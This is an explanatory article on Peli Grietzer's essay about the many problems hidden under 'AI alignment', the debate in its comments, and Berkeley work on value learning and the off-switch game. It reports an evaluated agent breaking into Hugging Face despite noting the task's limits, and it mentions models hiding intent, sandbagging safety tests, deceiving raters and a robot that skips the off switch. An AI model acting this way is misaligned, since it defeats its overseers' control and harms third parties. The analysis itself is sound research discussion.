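# "The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'": the case against a single alignment problem and against fixed goals for AI

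## The post and the six problems it finds under one word

*The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, by Peli Grietzer (2024), is a short essay on the vocabulary of AI safety. "Alignment" usually means making AI systems do, or want, what people intend or value. Grietzer argues that researchers, companies and lawmakers use "the alignment problem" for at least six different problems, as if it were clear which one they meant. Much of the essay argues against what Grietzer calls the Berkeley Model, a popular way of reducing the six to the single task of teaching an AI what humans value.

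Grietzer wrote the essay for the AI Objectives Institute, working from internal writings by Tushita Jha, who goes by TJ and comments online as particlemania. The institute published it on 5 February 2024, and it appeared on 21 May on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where people in AI safety often debate. The byline is Grietzer's, but according to a footnote the two drafted it together. Grietzer had been the institute's research fellow and Jha its research director. Jha has since rebuilt the argument for an academic audience with Svarc and Bagiński in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), which calls the essay an informal precursor to its taxonomy.

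The AI Objectives Institute is a non-profit lab that studies AI together with the institutions that build and use it. Its late co-founder, Peter Eckersley, was an Australian computer scientist who spent years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and helped create Let's Encrypt, a free service that lets websites encrypt their traffic. His homepage gives the institute's subject as artificial intelligence "and transformations of capitalism", and the second part of that phrase explains a lot about the essay. According to Grietzer, Eckersley thought that markets favour powerful profit-maximising AI that harms the public good, and that this extends a danger people already face from market failures and badly directed corporations. Eckersley also worked on SafeLife, an environment for testing the safety of systems that learn by trial and error, and wrote *Impossibility and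 Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), which argues against giving a highly capable AI a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. He died in September 2022.

### Some terms

An AI agent works toward a goal in a series of steps, for instance by running commands on a computer, whereas a plain chatbot only replies. In a takeover, such agents would gain so much power that nobody could stop or correct them. This could happen even if nobody built a malicious machine. Training can leave a system pursuing a goal that its makers never chose, which is roughly what Grietzer means by "emergent optimization". Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and no one able to switch the agent off.

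A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. An agent that has one picks the action with the highest expected number, which is the average of the possible outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, the agent would choose an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5, over a certain 4. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model.

### P1 to P6

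Grietzer labels the problems P1 to P6 and takes it as obvious that they differ. Examples support this, since work on any one of the six could succeed while another goes badly.

P1 is avoiding takeover from emergent optimization in AI agents. A good test of whether a model can copy itself onto other machines and keep running there would be progress on P1, but a model could pass it and still reject job applicants because of their skin colour at ten thousand companies. Jha and colleagues warn policymakers against confusing problems like these. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without distinguishing the senses of the word, so an official who orders an alignment audit may get a self-replication test when the worry was demographic bias, or the reverse.

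P2 is the problem of making an AI's information processing, or its reasoning, intelligible to people. Suppose a lab builds a tool that accurately translates a model's internal activity into English. An engineer learns from the output that the model flatters lonely users to keep them talking, but the company likes the extra revenue and ships the model anyway. The tool has fully succeeded at P2, yet human agency (P4) is worse off.

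P3 is making AIs good at solving problems as a user or designer specifies them, or task reliability for short. A standard example is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model tuned on human feedback to follow instructions. An AI that does every task exactly as specified could still help a user build a weapon. A commenter under the essay argued that a P3-aligned AI in the hands of a bad actor could even cause extinction. Harm can also occur without bad intent. Jha and colleagues point to recommender systems, the software that picks the next video, which can maximise clicks as their designers asked while users end up addicted or polarised.

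P4 is ensuring that AI systems enhance human agency rather than erode it. The AI Objectives Institute's own tool, Talk to the City, addresses this problem. It takes long written answers to a questionnaire, sorts them into distinct viewpoints and gives each viewpoint a chatbot that a policymaker can question. The institute had in mind uses ranging from union decisions to the needs of people in refugee camps. The Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI risk, recommended $500,000 in 2023 for this and one other project. The tool could work well for all these uses and still make no difference to a power-seeking AI agent.

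P5 is ensuring that advanced AI agents learn a human utility function. This is usually called value learning, in which the AI infers what people value from what they say and do. A system could become very good at this and still be dangerous, since a con artist also needs to know what the victim wants. Even a well-meaning AI that has learned perfectly what two groups of people want must still choose what to do where they conflict, and learning more about either group won't settle the choice. Eckersley's paper is about what goes wrong when an agent must pursue several objectives that "cannot be reduced to each other", a difficulty from which ethicists have proved impossibility theorems. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, takes this to mean that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand.

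P6 is ensuring that AI systems lead to desirable systemic and long-term outcomes. Work on it includes law and institutional reform, such as a rule that no single person may set the central task of a superhuman AI. P6 differs from the other problems because it describes the whole result. If P6 is fully solved, there has presumably been no disastrous takeover, so most of P1 is solved too. P2 wouldn't necessarily be solved, because a good future full of machines that nobody understands is strange but not contradictory. Partial progress on P6 is also possible without progress on P1, since a country might pass an excellent AI liability law and one of its labs might still lose control of a model.

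So the six problems aren't all the same sort of thing. P2 and P5 look like means, and P6 looks like the end that everything else serves. Jha and colleagues list only three problems: task reliability, takeover avoidance, and "social judiciousness". An AI system lacks social judiciousness when its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen bad trends in society. Their list has no separate headings for intelligibility and value learning. It is tidier, but it leaves out P5, the problem to which Grietzer thinks people most often reduce the rest.

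### The case against a single Alignment Problem

Laid out in steps, Grietzer's argument goes like this:

1. At least some people, in some contexts, call each of the six "the Alignment Problem".
2. The six are not interchangeable.
3. So anyone who puts one of them at the centre of AI safety relies on a theory of how the six relate, how hard each is and how much each matters.
4. Someone who just says "the Alignment Problem" can leave that theory unstated, and may never examine it.
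5. Talk of a single problem commits people in advance to finding a reduction, that is, one problem whose solution settles the others. It draws attention away from the possibility that the six need separate treatments.

There is decent evidence for the first step, at least for the main senses. The InstructGPT paper, which Jha and colleagues quote, described models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users", which is P3. In 2022, Quanta Magazine described alignment researchers as people who see machines' inability to discern what humans really want as an existential risk, which is P1 explained through P5.

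A commenter in the thread cites a workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as a case of "alignment" used mostly to mean task reliability. The commenter was right about the general usage, but the example doesn't support it. The workshop, *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists* (2024), was about aligning two groups of researchers. Moulin (2024), in the call for papers, gives the topic as the "(re)alignment of experimentalists and theorists".

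The cases above don't refute the second step, and the third follows from it. If P5 differs from P1, then someone who works on P5 to prevent a takeover must believe that an AI which has learned human values won't attempt one. That belief may be true, but it's a substantive claim about AI.

The argument depends on its fifth step. The first four alone support only the modest remedy of saying which problem you mean. Grietzer makes the stronger claim that the phrase itself inclines people to look for a single solution. As a matter of logic this is false, because many people use the single name without trying to reduce the problems to one. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) keeps the name "value alignment problem" but treats it as a class of problems and expressly denies that there is a single challenge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025)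 likewise speaks of "the alignment problem" and immediately divides it into sub-problems.

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, the second of these, is a weaker counterexample than it looks. It defines alignment as getting AI systems to do what we want, and to keep doing it as they become more capable, before dividing the problem. Its sub-problems, such as specifying what we want and getting the system to generalise correctly, are parts of that one aim. The definition already leaves out human agency and the long-term shape of society. So a writer can divide the problem carefully after reducing it to a single aim in the opening sentence, which is the sort of thing Grietzer worries about.

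The phrase matters most when policy depends on it. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Applying that rule requires a way to tell when the problem is solved, and somebody who thinks there are six problems can't say when the ban should lift without first saying which of the six must be solved. The fifth step is therefore best read as a claim about habit, that the name makes a reduction easy to assume but doesn't require one.

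Jha and colleagues go further than the essay did. They argue that the senses of alignment compete, because some interventions help with one and harm another, and that in such a case "there cannot be any single ideal which unifies them". This seems too strong. A drug can help the heart and harm the liver, and doctors still weigh both effects under the single heading of health. The trade-off does show that health can't be reduced to the heart. Grietzer needs the same conclusion about alignment, that it can't be reduced to one of its problems, and competition between the problems supports this better than mere difference does.

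### Task reliability and takeover

Grietzer's main example of the confusion is a dispute over whether incremental progress on P3 counts as alignment work. Many mainstream AI researchers say it does, while people in the core AI risk community dismiss it as capabilities research (work that simply makes AI more able) under a safety label. Grietzer thinks that to move past the dispute, both sides must state their theories of how progress on P3 affects progress on P1, but does not supply those theories.

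Mainstream researchers can hold that a takeover is just an extreme case of an AI not doing as it was told, so a reliable enough agent would never attempt one. They would then need to argue that reliability carries over from tasks people can check to situations where the agent is unwatched, is more able than its overseers and stands to gain by disobeying. Or they can hold that no takeover is coming, in which case P3 proves nothing about P1. Jha and colleagues think the camps must disagree about whether a takeover is coming, since almost nobody wants one. That inference is a bit hasty, because a researcher might find takeover plausible and think that no one can usefully work on it yet, but it does make the dispute about facts rather than a word.

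The other side has to spell out more of its case than it usually does. Its first claim is that good behaviour on checkable tasks is little evidence about P1, because an agent with a hidden aim has every reason to behave until it can safely stop. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI researchers found that training a model to produce inoffensive visible reasoning can teach it "to hide its intent". The second claim is that progress on P3 can make P1 worse, because competence makes an agent with bad aims more dangerous. A model that hallucinates less, or knows more about its own situation, may also be better at scheming against its overseers. The third claim is that the research adds capability that companies wouldn't have bought anyway, which is far from obvious given how much customers will pay for reliability.

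The theories lead to different explanations of an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes one agent, from an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A mainstream researcher can call this a failure of P3, since the agent broke the terms of its task, and conclude that the remedy is more P3. A critic can answer that training for task success produces agents that would sooner break the terms than fail. Both readings fit because "solving problems as specified" covers two skills, finishing the job and staying inside the limits, and the agent had plenty of the first. Anyone who says that P3 helps with P1 therefore has to say which skill they mean. The second is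 also harder to measure, since, as Jha and colleagues observe, it's usually simpler to check that a system does a fixed task than to check that it avoids all the ways of going wrong.

They also turn part of the dispute into questions that experiments could answer. How often do methods that reduce hallucination also raise the abilities a model would need for scheming? Does a model that understands its own situation better also become better at sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety test)? They give no results, but low numbers from such experiments would weaken the critics' second claim.

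### Takeover and human agency

One reader asked in the comments how P1 differs from P4, since people who lose control of the world to machines also lose their agency. Jha, commenting as particlemania, replied that the six are "very rough attempts at demarcating research tastes" and gave two ways to aim at P1 without much thought for P4. A person might campaign for a "Butlerian" pause, named after the ban on thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, or aim for "aligned paternalism", in which AIs are responsible for keeping humans happy and humans keep no autonomy. Conversely, people drawn to P4 tend to study the interface between humans and AI, and may give too little attention to agents that develop their own aims in training, even though their project depends heavily on that problem in the long run.

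Tastes can differ even where the problems overlap, so a list of "research tastes" doesn't by itself establish the second step of the argument. The two examples also differ in strength. A pause leaves human agency about where it was, so it shows only that someone could ignore P4. Paternalism does separate the problems, because it solves P1, on paper, while leaving P4 completely unsolved. But this depends on P1's wording, which concerns takeover "from emergent optimization". A regime of kindly machines that people built on purpose isn't emergent. Anyone who counts every permanent loss of human control as a takeover will say that P1 is unsolved there too, and for them P1 and P4 are much closer than the list suggests.

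## Should the word be kept? The comments and other critics of the term

### How the word was chosen

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to call its subject "Friendly AI". Someone who took part in changing the name recalls in a forum comment that MIRI wanted a more neutral one. "Friendly" suggested that the whole problem was to give a machine good values, but MIRI also meant the engineering that would let anyone point a powerful system at a chosen goal. According to another comment, based on a conversation with MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell was also looking for a new name. Neither side liked the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase, "the control problem". In 2014 Russell suggested "the alignment problem", and both started using it.

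Russell and MIRI turned out to mean different things by the term. Russell meant giving AI good goals that defer to people. MIRI meant getting good results from powerful AI by any technical means, which could include limiting its abilities or sealing it off from the world. An AI with terrible goals could be harmless under MIRI's approach.

The commenter who told this story warned that Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had skimmed it and remembered things a bit differently. The main dates have some support, though. Answering *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a forum user called davidad traces the term to "the value alignment problem" in an essay Russell wrote in November 2014. From there it passed to MIRI, and by 2016 to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Russell, who had suggested the word, never used it consistently and later settled on "the problem of control".

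### Christiano's narrower definition

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An AI that buys apples for its operator, not knowing that the operator prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned in this sense.

Most of Grietzer's six problems fall outside this definition. Task reliability (P3) requires skill as well as good motives, and good long-term outcomes (P6) require much more than those two. Value learning (P5) falls only partly inside, because an AI can be aligned before it has learned what its operator values, as long as it is trying to find out. Avoiding takeover (P1) is the closest match, since an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants won't knowingly seize power against the operator's wishes. Christiano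 wanted the definition to be this narrow because a broader one would include subproblems that are less urgent and probably need quite different techniques.

Christiano also admits that the definition is very imprecise. It isn't clear what counts as an AI system's motive, and "what the operator wants" is even less clear. Großmann lists four things an intention could be: an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. These can differ in a simple request. Someone who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight may be unhappy with one that has two overnight stops.

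MIRI's definition had the opposite fault of being too broad. On Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, MIRI described alignment as the whole topic of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. Christiano objected in a forum thread that almost everyone in AI thinks their work fits that description, including people who only make systems more capable. His logic seems right to me, since a word that covers nearly all AI research can't distinguish one kind from another.

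After a long argument over this, Christiano switched to the more specific term "intent alignment", which he uses in a December 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

According to the comment based on Yudkowsky's account, though, MIRI's side wanted a broad definition because a narrow one would suggest to idealistic young researchers that the field is about making AI useful to powerful people. That worry seems fairly well founded in hindsight. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026) describes how the word's meaning changed after GPT-3. GPT-3 was an OpenAI language model that predicted text and didn't follow instructions, so a user who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a list of fruit with their translations and let the model continue it. Further training turned such models into products that followed instructions, and researchers called this training alignment. Many of them stopped using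 the word to mean "getting the AI to want to do what you want" and used it to mean just getting the AI to do it.

### Keeping the word

One commenter on Grietzer's essay accepted its diagnosis but knew of no better word than "alignment", and pointed out that the essay didn't offer one. The commenter suggested that people be more specific, and so looked for existing names for each of the six problems.

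The remedy needs a specific name for each problem, and the search did not find them all. P2 has a good name, interpretability, and P5 has "value alignment". For P1 the commenter proposed "AInotkilleveryoneism", a deliberately clumsy coinage, and another reader replied that journalists who came across it would take the risk less seriously. The commenter knew of no good term for P3 or P6 and wanted to merge human agency (P4) into P6. They also wanted to add the problem of how a society avoids disaster when some of its members own powerful AIs that obey them. Specific names therefore separate P1, P2 and P5 fairly well, but they help least with P3, the problem at the centre of the dispute between mainstream researchers and the AI risk community.

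Another commenter defended "AI alignment" as the name of a broad field, like "ethics". Someone who says "I study ethics" might be working out how to assign donated organs or asking whether moral claims can be true, but the label is still informative. In a reply of 16 June 2024, TJ agreed that a name for the whole family would be reasonable and said that the trouble starts when people talk past each other. One of TJ's examples, the ICML workshop, doesn't fit. A better one is that many people in machine learning have picked up the idea that training a model on human ratings is "an alignment technique", and so associate alignment with task reliability.

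The comparison with ethics works for alignment as a field, but not for "the alignment problem", because nobody proposes to ban a technology until the ethics problem is solved. Philosophers also have settled names for the branches of ethics, so a hospital that needs advice on organ donation is unlikely to hire a specialist in the meaning of moral language by accident. The word "alignment" doesn't distinguish between the six on its own. That would be harmless if the narrower terms were well established, but the first commenter's search suggests that in AI they aren't.

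### Splitting or replacing it

*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* (2023) proposes two words in place of "alignment". "Aimability" means creating AI that does what its maker, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. "Goalcraft" means choosing the goals that would lead to the best outcomes. The post compares aimability to building a car engine and goalcraft to deciding where to drive. An engineer can build the engine without knowing much about where to drive, so a single name for both makes little sense. The post also argues that the lack of separate words is harmful because researchers drift toward aimability, where they can improve a metric and publish a paper, and leave the choice of goals to anyone who happens to take it up.

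The split between aimability and goalcraft divides P5 on Grietzer's list. Getting an agent to adopt a given set of values is aimability, and deciding whose values to give it is goalcraft. Part of P6 also falls under goalcraft. But P1 and P3, the two problems Grietzer most wants people to tell apart, both fall under aimability, because an agent that seizes power and an agent that makes mistakes in a spreadsheet have both failed to do what their makers intended.

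The proposal also leaves out harms that arise between systems. Ten thousand employers could each give an obedient AI a sensible goal and together leave workers with no bargaining power. That would be a failure of P4 and P6, with no obvious fault in the aiming or in any single goal. And the proposal assumes that aiming and choosing goals are independent, which Grietzer denies.

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, by a founding research director of the UK government's AI safety institute, draws more distinctions. It separates what an AI wants from what it can do, which distinguishes P3 from P1 and P5. It also separates alignment from assurance, meaning our ability to tell whether we've succeeded. P2 matters mostly for assurance, and a lab could in principle build a well-behaved model without being able to show that it behaves well. The essay also denies that alignment is sufficient for a good future,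 since AIs might faithfully serve companies that care more about profit than people. This distinguishes P6 from the other problems, though not clearly from P4.

The author thinks that all these confusions make the situation look safer than it is. That is plausible for the cases in the essay. If a company says its model is "aligned" because it behaved well in tests, a listener may take this as a promise about the model's motives, or even about the future of humanity.

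More precise terms can also change meaning. Christiano's "intent alignment" is about what an AI is trying to do, but *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* explains it as the AI behaving as intended. *Attunement, not alignment* (2026) makes the same change, crediting the term to Christiano and then describing models that "behave in accordance with the intention" of their designers. The apple-buying AI is aligned under Christiano's definition but arguably not under the one in these essays. Both essays are about the meaning of alignment and still lose the difference between trying and succeeding, so new vocabulary probably won't preserve it for long.

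Replacing the word altogether runs into similar trouble. *Don't call it AI alignment* recommends calling the field "AI safety". For the technical problem, it recommends either using "AI control" or giving up the idea that there is "one" problem, a suggestion close to Grietzer's. But the use of "safety" has shifted too, as *Alignment and safety part one* (2026) recounts. Around 2015, people worried about human extinction adopted "AI safety" partly because it sounded respectable and also covered things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. It then became too broad for them, and some moved to "alignment". Recently a researcher told the author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", though five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse.

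### Tools without goals

The commenter who looked for existing names had a more basic complaint about P3. In May 2024, the commenter argued that people have goals and a language model doesn't, so calling the model aligned with its user makes no more sense than calling an axe aligned with a woodcutter, since the axe helps bring down the tree without intending to.

The commenter's complaint holds only if alignment is a relation between two sets of goals. The word can be used more broadly, as when mechanics align wheels, which have no intentions. Jha and colleagues observe that people who disagree about alignment often disagree about what they're trying to align, as well as about the target. If the object is a tool and alignment means that it reliably does its job, a good axe is aligned. Christiano's definition mostly supports the complaint in the case of the axe, since he says that talk of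 alignment breaks down at very low levels of ability, for instance when an assistant can't recognise or communicate with its operator.

Comparing a language model to an axe was already a stretch in 2024, because a model could take instructions. The comparison fits the agents of late 2026 much less well, because an agent can exceed its authority, which an axe can't do even when it injures its owner. It makes sense to ask whether the agent that knowingly went out of scope in the Hugging Face attack was trying to do what its operators wanted, whatever was going on inside it. Großmann reports that OpenAI and METR now count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm.

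The commenter was partly right, because one word can hide the difference between pursuing a goal during a task and having an aim that lasts from one task to the next. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* says that even today's agents work more like tools that carry out an instruction and wait for the next, though it predicts that this will change because waiting for people is inefficient. Knowing how developers trained an agent also isn't enough to tell what it aims at. Christiano points out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to maximise their number of descendants.

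### Can alignment be solved?

*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* (2025) objects to the verb in "solving alignment", which suggests that a clever team could publish the answer and everyone else could implement it. The essay compares this to expecting a paper that solves marriage or geopolitics. Parents never finish raising a child the way a student finishes a sum, because the child, the parents and the world around them all change. People and AI systems will also change, so alignment would need constant renegotiation. The essay adds that it is unclear who "we" are in "what we want", since users, shareholders, majorities and developers want different things.

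The best reply came from a commenter who asked about an automated system that was good at managing, maintaining and negotiating. If it could keep the relationship in order as everything changed, building it would be a solution. Christiano's definition allows for this. An aligned assistant tries to find out what its operator wants, so it should notice or ask when the operator stops liking apples. Whether the assistant is trying to get the fruit order right could have a fixed answer even though the order keeps changing.

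*What is it to solve the alignment problem* gives another reason to think the phrase makes sense. It distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it by never building superintelligent agents, and from handling it safely but without the main benefits of superintelligence. Its definition of a solution doesn't require AI systems to share our values, so a solution doesn't have to wait until humans agree on them. As for the missing "we", a reader of the category-mistake essay replied that most societies already have a rough answer. Adults may run their own lives as long as they don't seriously harm others, and most AI companies' usage policies apply much the same rule to the use of AI.

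That rule helps with a user who wants a weapon, but much less with a dispute over how to share the wealth that AI produces, because the parties disagree about what counts as harm. So the charge is about right for P4 and P6, which concern how people live with AI over decades. It is too strong for P1, because whether a particular system will try to take over is a definite question, even if nobody can answer it yet.

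Still, researchers may have to solve P1 again for each new kind of system. Christiano notes that an aligned AI could build an unaligned one by mistake. AI companies plan to have their systems design more capable successors, and *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* warns that these might work so differently that today's methods for aligning and checking AI no longer apply.

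## Teaching AI a human utility function: the Berkeley Model and its three assumptions

The Berkeley Model reduces the other problems to value learning (P5). It is named after work in the late 2010s at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

In the Berkeley Model, an advanced AI agent is either aligned, with a human utility function, or unaligned and motivated to take over or eliminate humanity. If that is right, value learning is effectively necessary for avoiding a takeover, because any agent without human values will want to take over. It is also effectively sufficient for a good future, because agents with human values will create one. The main open question in AI safety would then be whether visible progress on task reliability is also progress on value learning.

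Grietzer accepts that serious arguments support this, chiefly that capable planners tend to seek power. Grietzer's complaint, as with "alignment" in general, is that people stop checking these arguments. Grietzer says technical researchers relied on the model less by 2024, but it still shaped a lot of big-picture debate about strategy.

### What the Berkeley researchers proposed

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it, a mistake. People can rarely state their objectives completely, and a very capable machine would pursue the incomplete version and might stop anyone from interfering. Russell wants machines that work for people's preferences while staying uncertain about what those preferences are. They would learn from people's choices, requests and commands, and even from what people leave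 undone, rather than have CHAI write human values into them.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a game between a human and a robot. A reward function scores each step of the game and depends on a quantity θ that only the human can see. Both players receive the same reward, so the robot does best by finding out what the human wants. The robot doesn't adopt the human's tastes, so when it sees that someone wants coffee, it should fetch the coffee rather than want some itself.

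In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that assumes the human makes whatever they like best will respond to two staples with 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human does better by giving up 0.02 at first to teach the robot.

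In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same four researchers applied this approach to switching a machine off. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or press the switch. Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4 (these numbers aren't the paper's). The human knows which it is.

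| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is the robot's best option because the human's decision carries information the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action turning out well and some to it turning out badly.

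The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the human in the illustration makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*, which beats switching off as long as *e* is below about 43%. A more confident robot will wait only if the human errs much less often. If it puts the probability of +10 at 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5, while waiting for a human who errs one time in ten is worth 8.45, so the robot goes ahead without asking. That is sometimes the right policy, as in the paper's example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong would also deny a competent adult the off switch.

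Both papers assume that the robot has something definite to learn. In the first, θ never changes during the game. In the second, a "key assumption" is that the human acts at least roughly according to a utility function. More recent work from Berkeley makes the same kind of assumption. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There were more than 10^400 possible plans, a big advance on earlier games of this kind, which had around ten possible goals or fewer. With a simulated builder, the assistant raised the completed share of the house from about 71% to 80% and reduced the builder's own actions from 200 to 158. But the software still fixes the plan before play starts, and the builder never changes it.

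### Is the Berkeley Model a strawman?

One commenter quoted Grietzer's criticism of value learning and said it seemed to come from someone who had misunderstood the Berkeley Model and "accidentally strawmanned it". The commenter hadn't explained the misunderstanding, so TJ asked what it was. CHAI's work suggests some answers.

Russell does not think value learning is sufficient for a good future. He asks whether provably beneficial superintelligent AI would bring a golden age and answers, "Not necessarily." Someone could deploy an unsafe system on purpose, or people could let machines run everything until they lost the ability to do it themselves. He also wants a theory of how AI systems fit into society, comparable to city planning for buildings, and he doubts that markets will do the job. This is close to the AI Objectives Institute's position.

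The division into two kinds of AI also leaves out the machine CHAI most wanted to build, a robot that defers to people because it hasn't yet learned what they want. Such a robot has neither a complete human utility function nor a goal of taking over.

In Grietzer's defence, the essay describes a popular view based on CHAI's work, and popular views are often cruder than the research behind them. But Grietzer quotes nobody who holds this view, so readers can't tell how common it is. The strawman charge is mostly right if the Berkeley Model is meant to be Russell's position. Even then, it doesn't refute the essay's criticisms, because CHAI's papers do assume a human utility function, and readers can judge the three assumptions Grietzer attacks regardless of who holds them.

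### Content indifference

Content indifference is the assumption that engineers can work out how to give an AI values without knowing which values they will be. Grietzer objects that some values may be easy to convey with one training method and very hard with another. For instance, scoring only results could teach an AI to win at chess but would be a poor way to teach it to keep secrets, since an undiscovered betrayal may not change the result.

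In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, had already made this argument in more detail. He calls the opposing view, that we can solve the technical problem first and then load whatever values we like, the "simple thesis". His main example is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the most happiness, has the same structure, but rights don't fit it. A right not to be tortured isn't just a large number that a larger number can outweigh, and it may be hard to guarantee that an agent trained to maximise reward will respect such a right.

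The best objection to this is that the simple thesis looks more plausible now than it did in 2020. Developers can now write a list of rights, a duty of honesty or a sales target in plain English and train a language model on any of them. Gabriel also thought that some moral theories need an agent that understands what a reason is, which was beyond most systems of the time, but current models discuss reasons fluently.

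Content indifference could still be false, because a model may state a value correctly but not follow it. Training that rewards completing a task might weaken a rule against deception faster than a rule about politeness, since deception sometimes helps complete the task. A lab could test this by giving copies of one model different values, training them all further in the same way, and measuring which values remain. If some values reliably disappeared first, content indifference would be wrong in a way that matters to engineers.

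CHAI's games allow for any preferences, but only if a reward function can express them. Learning from people still leaves a moral question. As Gabriel points out, somebody has to decide whose behaviour the machine learns from, and whether that includes sociopaths. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, reports that the choice of values has received much less study than the technical side, and that treating the two separately obscures how they interact.

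Grietzer also makes a point about timing that the success of language models doesn't answer. Early AI affects what people believe and who has money, so it affects the people who will later choose values for more powerful AI. If a few companies' chatbots have been most people's main source of political information for ten years, a public vote on what AI should value will partly reflect what those chatbots told voters.

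### The value-learning bottleneck

Another assumption of the Berkeley Model is that the central difficulty is teaching AI a human utility function. Grietzer answers that such teaching isn't clearly necessary, because people can be caring and helpful to their friends without fully knowing what those friends care about or plan to do with their lives.

The comparison is imperfect because friends already share a great deal, such as a dislike of pain and a rough idea of what counts as an insult, and one friend's mistake can do only limited damage. An AI that ran a hospital system would need more information. The larger problem is that CHAI mostly agrees with Grietzer here. Russell cites work showing that a robot with no information about a person's preferences will still tend to avoid disturbing things and to take actions that give the person more options. This may be what the commenter had in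 mind, since CHAI never relied on complete knowledge of human values to make its robots safe.

Grietzer also argues that value learning isn't sufficient, because understanding what people value is different from caring about it. The recent Hugging Face attack is good evidence for the difference, because the agent knew the limits of its task, which are much simpler than human values, and still went past them. Laidlaw and colleagues describe one way training can make this worse. When people rate an AI's answers, the AI can sometimes fool them into approving unhelpful ones, so the training rewards deception. An AI that understood its raters better would presumably be better at fooling them.

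In CHAI's games, a robot that understands what the human wants also cares about it, because its reward is assumed to be the human's reward. In Minecraft, the researchers could supply the true reward during training because software can check each block against the plan and give +1 for a correct move and −1 for a wrong one. Nobody has a similar program for checking actions against human values.

The objection therefore depends on what "learn" means. If it means "find out", Grietzer is right that learning isn't enough. If it means "acquire as a motive", the objection fails, because an agent that had learned human values probably wouldn't try to seize power against people's wishes. But then most of the difficulty lies in giving the agent that motive, and "value learning" is a misleading name for that.

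Grietzer thinks it may matter more that the bottleneck assumes a system has a single layer of goals. A deployed product combines a language model, further training on human ratings, the company's hidden instructions, connections to other software, an interface and the habits of its users. For example, the model behind a bank's chatbot may correctly assess that a customer can't afford a loan. But the bank instructs it to mention loans, the app makes "accept" the largest button, and customers have learned to press the largest button. Testing the model's understanding of human values would miss the effects of the instructions, the button and the customers' habits.

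This argument is strong for ordinary harms but weaker for takeover, since a single capable agent inside a larger product might be enough to cause a takeover. Even then, the agent's surroundings matter, because testing one agent alone could have missed the influence of its peers in the Hugging Face attack.

### Is there a utility function to learn?

Two related critiques are more fundamental than Grietzer's because they concern whether people have the kind of values that CHAI's robots are supposed to discover. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to three assumptions they call preferentist: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an aligned AI should satisfy one person's preferences or some aggregate of many people's.

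One of their objections is that preferences can be incomplete. Someone might be unable to decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a violinist. If both careers had exactly the same utility, an extra £500 a year for nursing would decide it, but for most people it wouldn't. No pair of utility values correctly describes this person's preferences. This undermines the off-switch result, which needs a human whose decision reveals whether the action is good for them. A defender could say that the person does have a preference but hasn't discovered it, and Russell notes that researchers have extended these games to people who don't know their own preferences. That reply works only if more thought or experience would settle the choice, and some choices may stay hard however long people think.

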